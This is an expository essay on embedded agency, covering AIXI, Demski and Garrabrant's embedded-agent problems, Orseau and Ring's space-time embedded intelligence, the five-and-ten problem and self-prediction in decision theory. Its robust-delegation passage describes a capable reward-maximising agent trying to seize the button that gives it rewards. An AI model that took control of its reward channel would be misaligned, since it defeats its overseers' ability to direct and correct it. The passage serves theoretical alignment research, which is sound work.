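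Some systems seem to produce their own boundaries. *Enaction for QBists* (Gefter, 2024) describes the *enactive* approach, which treats cognition as something a living body does to stay alive. A cell's metabolism produces the membrane that separates the cell from its surroundings. The cell has to let nutrients in while staying distinct, and enactivists think that agency begins with the need to regulate this exchange.

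But even a cell has more than one boundary. Gefter mentions the internal skeleton that gives it shape, and immune reactions that distinguish the cell from intruders without forming a surface. Enactivists also allow tools and surroundings to be part of a mind, and let the line between subject and object shift with the context. So a human Alice's polaroid can be part of her when she is measuring photons, even though her metabolism doesn't produce it.

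## From the agent-environment loop to embedded agency

Theorists of rational choice usually fix the boundary between agent and environment before they start. In the standard model from artificial intelligence, the two take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. They interact in no other way, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

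*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the agent-environment loop with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal Alexei. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. Let $a$ be an action, $o$ an observation and $r$ a reward, and let $m$ now be the number of the last step. At step $k$, AIXI chooses

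$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ is a program, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum runs over the programs that respond to the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ with exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for every bit, so shorter programs count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end.

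Everything to the left of the bracket is planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each $\max$ picks the best action given the percepts so far. The $\arg\max$ returns the action that starts the best plan.

Suppose Alice uses this formula to set her polaroid. One step remains, and only two programs fit her past results. In the 10-bit program, tilting the polaroid earns a reward of 1 and leaving it upright earns nothing. In the 12-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The programs' weights are $1/1024$ and $1/4096$, a ratio of 4 to 1, so the expected reward is 0.8 for tilting and 0.2 for leaving it upright, and she tilts it. If she had more steps left and tilting earned no reward, she would discard the 10-bit program.

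The ratio depends on $U$, since another universal machine might need 12 bits for the first environment and 10 for the second. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) raises a similar but broader objection, that software affects the world only through the hardware that interprets it, so claims about the performance of software alone are subjective. The paper compares separating software from hardware to Descartes' separation of mind from body.

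### A specified algorithm outside the world

AIXI doesn't fit either of the two treatments. The operational theory leaves out Alice's method of choosing, her goals and her prior beliefs. AIXI includes all three. The rewards supply the goal, the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ supply the prior beliefs, and the formula determines the action. But the formula isn't part of any program $q$, so the actions still enter the environment as inputs that nothing in it produces.

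| | How the agent chooses | Where the agent is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External treatment | unspecified | outside | Alice as the letter $x$ |
| Dualist model | specified | outside | AIXI |
| Physical treatment | specified | inside | Alice as a circuit |

The notation for AIXI's environments shows their likeness to the operational theory. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write $\nu(e_{1:t}\|a_{1:t})$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The actions appear to the right of the bar, as Alice's setting does in $p(a|x)$. Percept $t$ can depend only on actions up to step $t$, which is the counterpart of the causality axiom.

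The agent and the environment also differ in what they can compute. Every $q$ is an ordinary program, but no program can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, because that would require knowing what every program will eventually print. Demski and Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. AIXI therefore can't consider the possibility that its environment contains another AIXI.

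### Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. They call her an *embedded agent* and list four ways she differs from him. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of parts similar to those of everything around her.

These features depend on one another. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts that she can rearrange. A large enough environment may contain copies of her, and it is then unclear which outputs are hers. Demski and Garrabrant use the four features to divide the subject into four problem areas, which also overlap.

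*Decision theory* concerns how an embedded agent should choose. Alexei can treat the game as a function and look for the input with the best result, but Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her world. Sometimes the result also depends on what she would have done in another situation. In one example, Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars whichever card she drew, and Bob's scoring rule rewards an honest estimate.

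If Alice draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing, since Bob will say 0. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says $\tfrac12$ every time and she loses 25 cents. What Bob says about a hidden card therefore depends on her whole policy, but in the AIXI formula, percepts can depend only on the actions the agent has actually taken. An environment program could imitate Bob only by containing Alice's policy, and if Alice is AIXI, no program contains it.

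*Embedded world-models* are models that fit inside an agent smaller than its world. Alexei can start with a list of hypotheses that includes the truth and rule out the others, but Emmy's list may not include it, and then learning from evidence can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but Emmy considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When there have been ten more heads than tails, she is 98 per cent sure that the coin favours heads. With a fair coin, tails will eventually be ten ahead, and she will be just as sure of the opposite, so her opinion can swing back and forth forever.

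AIXI's predictions have some protection against this. Its total prediction loss in bits exceeds that of any program $q$ on its list by at most about $\ell(q)$, whether or not the list includes the truth. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that existing proofs that its *actions* are good assume the list includes the truth.

*Robust delegation* is the problem of building a more capable successor, or becoming one, without losing the original goal. Suppose programmers give AIXI a reward by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. Taking control of the button yields more reward than pleasing the programmers, so a sufficiently capable agent will try to take it. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that instead scores the predicted outcomes of its plans with its current utility function. A plan to tamper with that function gets a low score because the agent scores it with the current function,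 not the altered one. But somebody still has to specify a function that captures what the programmers want.

The last area, *subsystem alignment*, arises because an agent's parts can work against it. Emmy may solve a problem by searching through many programs and keeping one that does well in tests. Suppose she needs a program that prints 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among programs of length $L$ that ever print a 0, the longest time before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of $L$. So in the worst case, no feasible amount of testing would be enough, and Emmy would have to understand the program.

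### A robot that scraps its own computer

The best-known example of a dualist agent going wrong is one that destroys the hardware it runs on. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses a version in which the agent drops an anvil on itself.

A robot in a warehouse earns 1 point for each crate it moves and 2 points for scrapping a piece of old machinery. It can do one job per step, and six steps remain. The computer that controls the robot is in the same warehouse, and the robot can scrap the computer too. If the robot moves a crate at every step, it earns 6 points. If it scraps the computer now, it earns 2 points and then does nothing, because nothing is left to control it.

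An agent that plans with the AIXI formula gets a different answer. Suppose the program it weights most heavily is a detailed simulation of the warehouse, including the computer. The simulated computer is smashed in the first step, but the later $\max$ signs in the formula still supply the best actions from outside the simulation. The simulated robot therefore moves five more crates. The plan scores $2+5=7$, so the agent scraps its computer.

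Some programs on AIXI's list do give the right total, such as the same simulation with an extra clause that makes all rewards 0 once the computer is gone. If the clause takes 10 bits, this program starts with about a thousandth of the simpler one's weight, and the plan still scores about 6.995. Experience could raise the longer program's weight, but the obvious experience is the loss of the agent's own computer, after which the agent can't learn. The agent can watch other computers break, but that never stops its own actions from reaching the environment.

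The claim that a dualist agent can't represent its own destruction needs qualifying, because the agent can represent the rewards ending. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, probabilities in this field often add up to less than 1 to allow for interactions that stop. But the agent can't represent that its future choices depend on a physical object, and that damaging this object would end those choices or make them worse. Suppose a blow to the computer left it running but made it pick jobs at random. The formula would still plan as if every later choice were the best one. *The Problem with AIXI* adds that a sensor pointed at the agent's own memory wouldn't help, since predicting what the sensor shows is different from believing that one's choices depend on it.

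Rewards can correct the robot's behaviour without correcting its belief. If the robot loses 3 points for touching the computer's case, scrapping the computer scores 4, so the robot moves crates instead. But the engineers have to foresee every way the robot could damage itself, and the penalty has to come before the damage.

### When a subsystem counts as embedded

Alice as a circuit avoids the robot's mistake only because she doesn't plan. Her interface and policy are fixed, so she lacks two of Emmy's four features.

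The difference shows up in the equations $m'=f(m,s)$ and $a=g(m')$, where $m$ is again the contents of memory and $s$ is the sensory input. The world can affect the machine only through $s$. The functions $f$ and $g$ are not states of anything, so nothing can change them. A machine described this way is a physical subsystem, but a model of an embedded agent must also let the world affect the agent in ways other than through its input.

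Take the machine that tilts the polaroid when the number of blocked photons is odd, which is when $m'=1$. Now store its rule in a bit $r$ and let

$$a=m'\oplus r,$$

where $a=1$ means "tilt". With $r=0$ this is the old machine, and with $r=1$ it tilts the polaroid when the number is even. If $r$ is a bit on a real chip, heat from a nearby lamp might flip it.

The old machine had exactly one agent function, so its inputs up to any moment determined what it did next. The new one can receive the same inputs on two occasions and act differently because the lamp was on the second time. Its percepts therefore no longer include everything that has influenced it. Information can also leave the machine without passing through its outputs, since someone with a probe could read $r$ and know the rule before the machine had done anything. The machine also affects its surroundings in ways that don't count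 as outputs, for example by giving off heat when it clears its memory.

Adding a sensor for $r$ would let the machine detect changes to its rule, but the instructions for using the sensor would also be bits on the chip, which the lamp could flip. A larger input channel helps with particular dangers, but some influences will still change the machine without passing through that channel.

New sensors are also a problem for an agent with a fixed sensory boundary. In the comments on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, one participant asks why an agent would need to do without such a boundary, since a pre-processor can convert whatever it senses into a standard format. Another asks in reply what happens when somebody adds a sensor. An agent whose policy maps a fixed set of inputs to actions has no entry for the new signals. The second participant suggests an agent that can treat any event in its computer's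 memory as an observation. Such an agent would need a *bridge hypothesis*, a belief about how its experiences correspond to physical events.

Some cases fall between the subsystem with clean channels and the fully embedded agent. Wigner can scramble his friend's memory without going through her senses, but the gates that make up her policy don't change. The Cartesian frames in the previous section allow several boundaries around an agent in one world, but each frame still has a fixed list of options for the agent and another for the environment.

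### Letting the environment run the agent

Earlier measures of intelligence kept the agent outside its environment, a restriction that *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes in two stages. One earlier measure, Shane Legg's, scores a policy by its rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. AIXI scores highest, but the measure ignores the time and memory an agent needs. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* includes these limits. It runs the policy on a given machine for a fixed time at each step, say a hundredth of a second, and uses a default action if the policy hasn't produced one. The machine is still outside the environment, however.

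In the first stage, Orseau and Ring let the environment hold the agent's code and memory. At each step, the agent's current policy proposes a next policy, which the environment may accept, alter or erase. Even at this stage, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment, because an environment that can read the agent's code could give that agent a reward of 0 forever and all the others a reward of 1.

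An unlimited computer outside the environment still runs the code at this stage. In the second stage, the environment runs it. Let $\pi_t$ be whatever is in the agent's part of the world at time $t$. The best agent is then

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t|\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state of the agent's part of the world, given its history $\pi_{<t}$. The function $u$ scores the history, $\gamma_t$ weights time $t$, and $V$ is the expected total from then on. The initial program $\pi_1$ has a maximum length, which Orseau and Ring interpret as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write.

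The formula contains no actions and no percepts. AIXI has a $\max$ at every step, but this formula has only one, at the start, when somebody chooses the initial program. After that, everything follows from $\rho$. The warehouse robot's mistake can't occur in this calculation if $\rho$ is accurate, because no later actions arrive from outside. A program that scraps its computer scores 2 and one that moves crates scores 6, so the formula selects the second.

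Orseau and Ring's example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The score is 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best starting square may have to detect and avoid them. The heart may drift away from where it began, and the line between agent and environment may soon disappear. From then on, $\pi_t$ only describes the part of the world that determines the score.

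This is the most complete version of the physical treatment in this literature. It also shows that adding Alice's hardware to the model of her circuit would close the gap between subsystem and embedded agent for her, since nothing in the model would protect her policy any longer. But the gap would move to the choice of the initial program, $\pi_1$, which would come from outside the model. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program exercise genuine choice, and then note that the programmers are part of the environment too.

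Demski and Garrabrant object to this outside position because the definition requires a kind of superintelligent designer who surveys reality and places an agent in it, while an embedded agent has to work out how to think from inside the world. The formula identifies the best program for a designer without specifying how that program should reason about itself. Orseau and Ring acknowledge this, but say they don't have to specify it because whatever program scores highest will handle self-reference as well as it needs to. Wyeth and Hutter instead think the model covers every problem of embeddedness, but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. The theory depends almost entirely on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring say we know far too little about the $\rho$ of our own universe.

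### Predicting actions along with percepts

A less drastic approach keeps the loop but changes the agent's beliefs about it. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ and considers all the programs that might be generating that sequence. Its hypotheses therefore have to explain the agent's own actions as well as its percepts.

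This changes what the agent learns from acting. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent tilts the polaroid nine times in ten and the detector clicks. Under the second, it tilts one time in ten and the detector stays silent. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat its choice to tilt as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so it assigns probability $\tfrac12$ to a click. Joint AIXI does treat the choice as evidence, so it assigns probability 0.9. The difference is like that between intervening, $do(\text{tilted})$, and observing that the polaroid is tilted.

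Treating one's own choice as evidence may be useful when the environment contains a copy of the agent, though it looks like superstition when a common cause is unlikely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that thinks its twin will match its choice nine times in ten expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. A dualist agent treats the twin's move as independent of its own, so defecting always looks better to it. Decision theorists disagree about which agent is right. The paper uses the case to motivate *embedded Bayesian agents*, whose hypotheses describe the agent and the environment jointly, so that the two may depend on each other.

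People had generally assumed that joint AIXI would learn badly, and Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove it. They used one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to the correct percept, even though that percept is always the bit it has just sent. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment easily.

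The result is limited because an adversary picks the actions, which no program can generate, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The probabilities that joint AIXI assigns to the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter also found that if one rescales them to add up to 1 each time, the agent eventually predicts every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever actions the adversary picks. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

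Even with good predictions, joint AIXI would probably still scrap its computer. It can consider a hypothesis in which the robot stops after the computer breaks. But it plans with the same series of $\max$ signs as ordinary AIXI, so it calculates what would happen if it scrapped the computer and then moved a crate. Any hypothesis in which the robot stops loses its weight in that calculation, because it rules out the second action. *Self-AIXI*, another of Wyeth and Hutter's variants, is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead. It could predict that its actions would stop if it scrapped the computer, and so choose the crates. However, its prior treats the agent and the environment as independent, so it couldn't infer this from what it knows about computers in general.

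A further variant uses *reflective oracles* to address AIXI's inability to consider environments as powerful as itself. These oracles, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed, are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. They avoid contradictions by giving random answers where a definite one would be paradoxical. If an agent has such an oracle, its hypotheses can describe the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely if it runs long enough. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies for an agent that could make itself faster or smarter.

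Joint AIXI may not be able to describe itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that probably no program can approximate Joint AIXI from below, although a program can do this for each environment it considers. Its hypotheses may therefore not include the process that produces its history.

### The case for the dualist model

Orseau and Ring want to replace the dualist model, but they say it has been quite successful as a working hypothesis. A chess program can safely ignore the computer it runs on, because none of its moves can damage the computer. Wyeth and Hutter found joint AIXI so hard to analyse that they think Hutter was right to start with a separate agent. Demski and Garrabrant regard AIXI as a good theory of Alexei, even though nobody could run it, and would like to understand Emmy as well.

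A rough bound shows when the idealisation is safe. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance, at each step, that something changes the agent's policy without going through its percepts. The chance of any such change over $m$ steps is at most $m\varepsilon$. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, these changes make the dualist forecast of a plan's expected reward wrong by at most $m\varepsilon R$. For a program on a well-made chip, $\varepsilon$ might be one in a trillion, so the error over a million steps would be at most a millionth of $R$. Skulls give people similar protection, and Orseau and Ring mention them as part of the reason why intelligent agents last as long as they do.

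But $\varepsilon$ has to be small for every plan the agent considers, and it is 1 for a plan that scraps the computer. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest forecast will tend to find such plans, because the forecast is too high for exactly those that endanger the policy. The dualist model therefore becomes less safe as an agent's options expand from a short list of harmless actions to almost anything.

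Hutter apparently thinks the anvil won't matter in practice. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed it with him, his view is roughly that an agent with a camera will see itself act, much as people see their own hand when they write. It will then form a model of its hardware from what it sees, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the anvil hits.

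The agent might still learn indirectly to protect its computer. It could calculate what it would have chosen at each step, compare this with what the camera shows it doing, and attribute any mismatch to the environment. If engineers tampered gently with the computer, the agent would learn that disturbing it disrupts the agent's actions, and could predict that an anvil would do worse. It would learn this without believing that the computer makes its choices. However, a real machine can only approximate AIXI. If a later, better approximation disagreed with what the machine had done, the machine might mistake its own earlier errors for interference.

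## Agents that have to predict their own choices

An agent that learns how its own hardware works can form beliefs about what that hardware will do next, including which choice it is about to make. An external chooser doesn't appear in its own model, so it never has to predict its own choices. The operational theory gives no probability for Alice's setting, and AIXI's programs predict its percepts but not its actions. But if Alice is part of the world she is modelling, a full prediction of that world includes her own next action.

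### Probabilities for one's own acts

Decision theorists disagree about whether she should have a probability for that act. Leonard Savage kept acts and states apart. In his theory the agent is uncertain about the state of the world, so states have probabilities, while an act only assigns a consequence to each state. Richard Jeffrey treated an act as one more proposition that may be true or false. He defined the expected utility of an act $A$ as

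$$\sum_S P(S|A)\,U(S\wedge A),\qquad P(S|A)=\frac{P(S\wedge A)}{P(A)},$$

where the sum runs over the states $S$. The formula needs a probability for $A$, and it breaks down if that probability is zero.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn side with Savage on this point. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this thesis. The weak version says that an agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among, and the strong version says that she assigns them no probabilities at all. Other people may still predict her choice, and Levi also allows that she can predict choices she will make later.

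The strong thesis rules out more than it first seems to. If a photon is vertically polarised, it always passes an upright polaroid and passes a tilted one half the time. If Alice expects a click with probability 0.85, her probability for leaving the polaroid upright has to be

$$\frac{0.85-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.7.$$

If she has no probability for her setting, she can't have one for the click either. Levi and Spohn accept this consequence. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, finds it much harder to accept. Suppose he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday. On their view, he can't have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy.

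He also objects that agents would have to give up the probabilities for no reason. Suppose Alice has tilted the polaroid on three days in ten, and walks to work thinking that she will tilt it today with probability 0.3. When she starts to deliberate, she would have to drop this number even though she has learned nothing relevant to it.

### The betting argument

Levi and Spohn's main argument starts from the idea that a probability is a *betting rate*. If Alice's probability for an event is $\tfrac23$, she should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of the prize for a bet on it.

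Suppose she prefers the upright polaroid by 4 units of utility, and someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she tilts it. Her net gain would be 5, which outweighs her preference, so she takes the bet and tilts. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so she refuses and leaves the polaroid upright. In both bets, the price is two-thirds of the prize. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and not on the ratio of price to prize, so it doesn't measure a probability. This is Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument.

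Levi's version concerns a bet that pays $S$ if she takes the option she prefers, which is leaving the polaroid upright. She can accept or refuse the bet, and she can tilt the polaroid or leave it upright. Accepting the bet and leaving the polaroid upright is at least as good as any other combination at every price up to $S$, so her betting rate is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she won't tilt it. Levi thinks an option is available to someone only if she regards it as a serious possibility, so tilting is no longer available. Only the rational options are then available, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she assigns probabilities to her options.

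Rabinowicz replies that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will swerve. Similarly, Alice may be willing to bet and leave the polaroid upright without being willing to bet at any price up to $S$. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that in his scenario the combination is an option, so Alice has no doubt she can carry it out. He adds that if she considers the bet alone, she isn't deliberating about the polaroid.

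That answer protects the argument but limits what it shows. Levi adds that he always meant the argument to be conditional on probabilities being betting rates, and he grants that Alice could have probabilities for her acts that play no part in her deliberation. Rabinowicz agrees that she has no betting rates for these acts, and concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates. Hájek illustrates the difference with his own confidence that he will fall asleep tonight, which is high, although he would probably lie awake if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep.

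Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could, in principle, measure the missing probability. Alice agrees to either buy or sell a bet that she will tilt, and the other party decides which. If she has no idea which they will choose, the arrangement gives her no reason to tilt or not to tilt. Suppose her probability for tilting is 0.3 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 4, she would lose 1 on average as a buyer and gain 1 as a seller. If she is cautious and judges each price by its worse case, she will accept only a price of 3, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely have no idea at all what the other party will decide.

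Hájek also disputes the inference that if Alice is certain she will choose rationally, she is certain what she will choose. She may be deliberating because she hasn't worked out which option is best.

### What could such a probability be for?

Spohn also argues that an agent's probabilities for her own acts are useless, since she picks the act she likes best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz responds with Death in Damascus, a case where they matter. A man has to choose between two cities, and Death is waiting in whichever one he has been reliably predicted to visit. As he leans towards either city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so the other looks better. Describing this requires probabilities for his own act. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent repeatedly raises the probability of the options that look better than her current mixture of options, until the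 probabilities settle.

James Joyce uses these probabilities differently. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his view that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling. If Alice comes to believe that she is deciding to tilt the polaroid, her belief makes it true that she is, so she may ignore her record of tilting it on three days in ten. Joyce thinks she needs such beliefs to see her act as caused by her decision, but he agrees that the probability of an act is never a reason to perform it.

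Liu and Price conclude that the dispute is largely about words. Frank Ramsey classed Alice's growing inclination to tilt as an intention, while Joyce classes it as a belief. Both let her disregard the ordinary evidence about what she will do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) separates the two attitudes with the example of a volunteer who is told by researchers that they will use a chip in her brain to send her for a walk at lunchtime. Her prediction that she will walk rests on evidence, whereas a decision to walk would rest on her reasons for walking.

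A physical Alice can clearly store the number 0.3 in memory while she is deciding, and she can ignore it or use it. Levi objects to using it to calculate the value of her options. The weak thesis is harder to dismiss, because an agent that is certain of its own act can make serious mistakes.

### Five dollars or ten

In the *five-and-ten problem*, a program has to take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and the code of its small world, in which it gets whatever it takes. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the money it ends up with. It searches through all proofs up to some large length for one that establishes

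$$(A=5\to U=u)\ \wedge\ (A=10\to U=v)$$

with $u$ greater than $v$. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks like a careful rule, since it settles for five only with a proof that five is better.

Now let $P$ be the sentence "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$", and suppose that $P$ has a proof.

1. The program finds the proof and takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
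2. It gets five dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic an "if–then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.

So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The program's own theory can follow this reasoning, because the program knows its own code. *Löb's theorem* then finishes the job. If a theory proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$", it also proves $P$. The program therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the five. (For a search of limited length, a version of the theorem for bounded proofs gives the same result once the limit is high enough.)

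The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $Q$ that is equivalent to "if $Q$ is provable, then $P$". Suppose $Q$ is provable. Since the proof can be checked within the theory, the theory also proves that $Q$ is provable, and from these two results it proves $P$. By assumption, $P$ is true if it is provable, so $P$ is true. This shows that if $Q$ is provable, then $P$. That statement is equivalent to $Q$, so the theory proves $Q$, and therefore $P$.

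The program has made no logical mistake. $P$ is true because the program takes the five. But the program needed information about what *would* happen if it took the ten, and the "if–then" of standard logic doesn't express that.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that the program can just as easily prove that taking the ten dollars gives it ten dollars. Under the rule above, however, that proof doesn't cancel the spurious one. A program that acted on the first proof it found would probably take the ten, because the sensible proof is much shorter, but in a more complicated world the sensible proof might be longer. The same discussion attributes the problem to the rule "if I can prove that $x$ is better than $y$, do $x$", which can make choosing $x$ a fixed point even when $x$ is worse.

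Few real agents choose by searching for proofs. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) say that reasoning about the world through formal logic isn't realistic. They defend it as a starting point because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, including the code of an agent's own future versions. An agent that uses probabilities instead can have a similar problem. If it is certain that it will take the five, then $P(A=10)=0$, and Jeffrey's formula leaves the value of taking the ten undefined. If the agent then assigns the ten a low value, it will take the five and never find out that the value was wrong.

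### Repairs

One repair is to have the program first look for a proof that it won't take some particular bill, and take that bill at once if it finds one. The first step of the argument then fails, because a proof of $P$ no longer guarantees that the program takes the five. The program might first find a proof that it won't take the ten, and take the ten. To exclude this, the theory would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent theory of this kind can do so. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers that theorem just before Löb's, from which it also follows. If a theory proved that no contradiction is provable, it would prove "if a contradiction is provable, then the contradiction is true", and by Löb's theorem it would prove the contradiction.

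Another repair is to make the program act at random occasionally. If it chooses between the bills by coin toss one time in a hundred, taking the ten always has a probability of at least 0.005, and Jeffrey's formula works. Both repairs enforce something like the weak thesis, because they keep the agent from being certain that it won't perform a given option.

An embedded agent can't start again if a random act switches it off, and taking the ten by accident may have different consequences from taking it on purpose. Some people have proposed letting the agent learn from simulated worlds in which the coin landed differently, so that it rarely has to explore in its own world. But this works only if the environment isn't doing the same, which is an odd assumption when the environment may contain other agents.

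A program might also doubt its hardware, and so assign a small probability to taking the ten. Its evidence about the ten would then come from cases where something had broken, which might make the ten look bad. A more radical option is a relevance logic, in which an "if–then" sentence needs a real connection between its parts. The second half of $P$ would no longer be true merely because the program takes the five. The logic would still have to be strong enough for reasoning about programs, and it would need a rule for when such a sentence is true.

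### A device that does the opposite

The contrary program shows how a prediction can fail because the system being predicted receives it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that it may be impossible to predict what a free agent will do, even if the predictor has full information about her and she uses no randomness. The argument doesn't depend on any trait unique to people.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red if someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green if someone feeds it "red". The box is deterministic, and anyone could build it with a few dollars' worth of parts. An intelligence inside a deterministic universe that had to tell the box its prediction would be wrong every time, even if it knew the laws and the complete state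 of that universe. Laplace thought this knowledge would be enough to predict everything.

Ismael answers that nothing inside the universe can have the information that Laplace assumed. However many past events a predictor knows about, Newton's laws allow a further object that would change what happens next. To derive the future, the predictor would also need to know that it had left nothing out, and no collection of local facts establishes that. In special relativity, an event tomorrow depends on everything in a cross-section of its past light cone, and some of that is too far away for a signal to have reached the predictor today. Determinism is a relation between total states of the universe, so it doesn't imply that any part of the universe can predict the rest.

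But missing information can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the box is in a sealed laboratory and nothing from outside will disturb it for the next second. Alice knows how it works, so she has all the information she needs. She can feed it "green" and correctly write "red" in her notebook, but she can't feed it a correct prediction, because it will show the opposite colour. The device therefore shows only that some predictions fail when the predictor has to reveal them to a working device. It gives no reason to doubt determinism, and an observer can still predict correctly if she keeps the prediction to herself. Ismael also discusses the peculiar logic of predicting something that depends on the prediction.

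An agent that predicts its own act can't easily avoid knowing the prediction. If Alice always did the opposite of what she expected, her expectation would always be wrong. If she always did what she expected, either expectation would be correct, which is Joyce's case of a self-fulfilling belief. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael argues that this kind of self-reference, combined with a thermodynamic gradient, makes an embedded agent's knowledge of the future unstable.

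Allowing the prediction to be a probability sometimes makes a correct prediction possible. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of green, and let $f(p)$ be the probability that the box then flashes green. The prediction is correct when $f(p)=p$. If $f$ is continuous, some prediction is correct, because a continuous curve from the left side of the unit square to the right must meet the diagonal. With $f(p)=1-p$, the correct prediction is ½. But if the box always flashes green when $p$ is below ½ and always flashes red otherwise, $f$ jumps from 1 to 0 without ever equaling $p$, so no prediction is correct.

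### Breuer's theorem

Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that an observer can't distinguish all the states of a system that contains her. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) expresses the result using *restricted states*, which describe the observer's part of the system. If two states of the system have the same restricted state, the observer can't tell them apart, and at least one such pair always exists.

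In the classical case, this follows from counting. If Alice's memory has three bits and the laboratory, including her memory, has five, then the laboratory has 32 possible states and her memory has only 8, so some different laboratory states must correspond to the same memory state. More time and better instruments wouldn't help, since a new instrument that stored its results would also increase the number of possible laboratory states.

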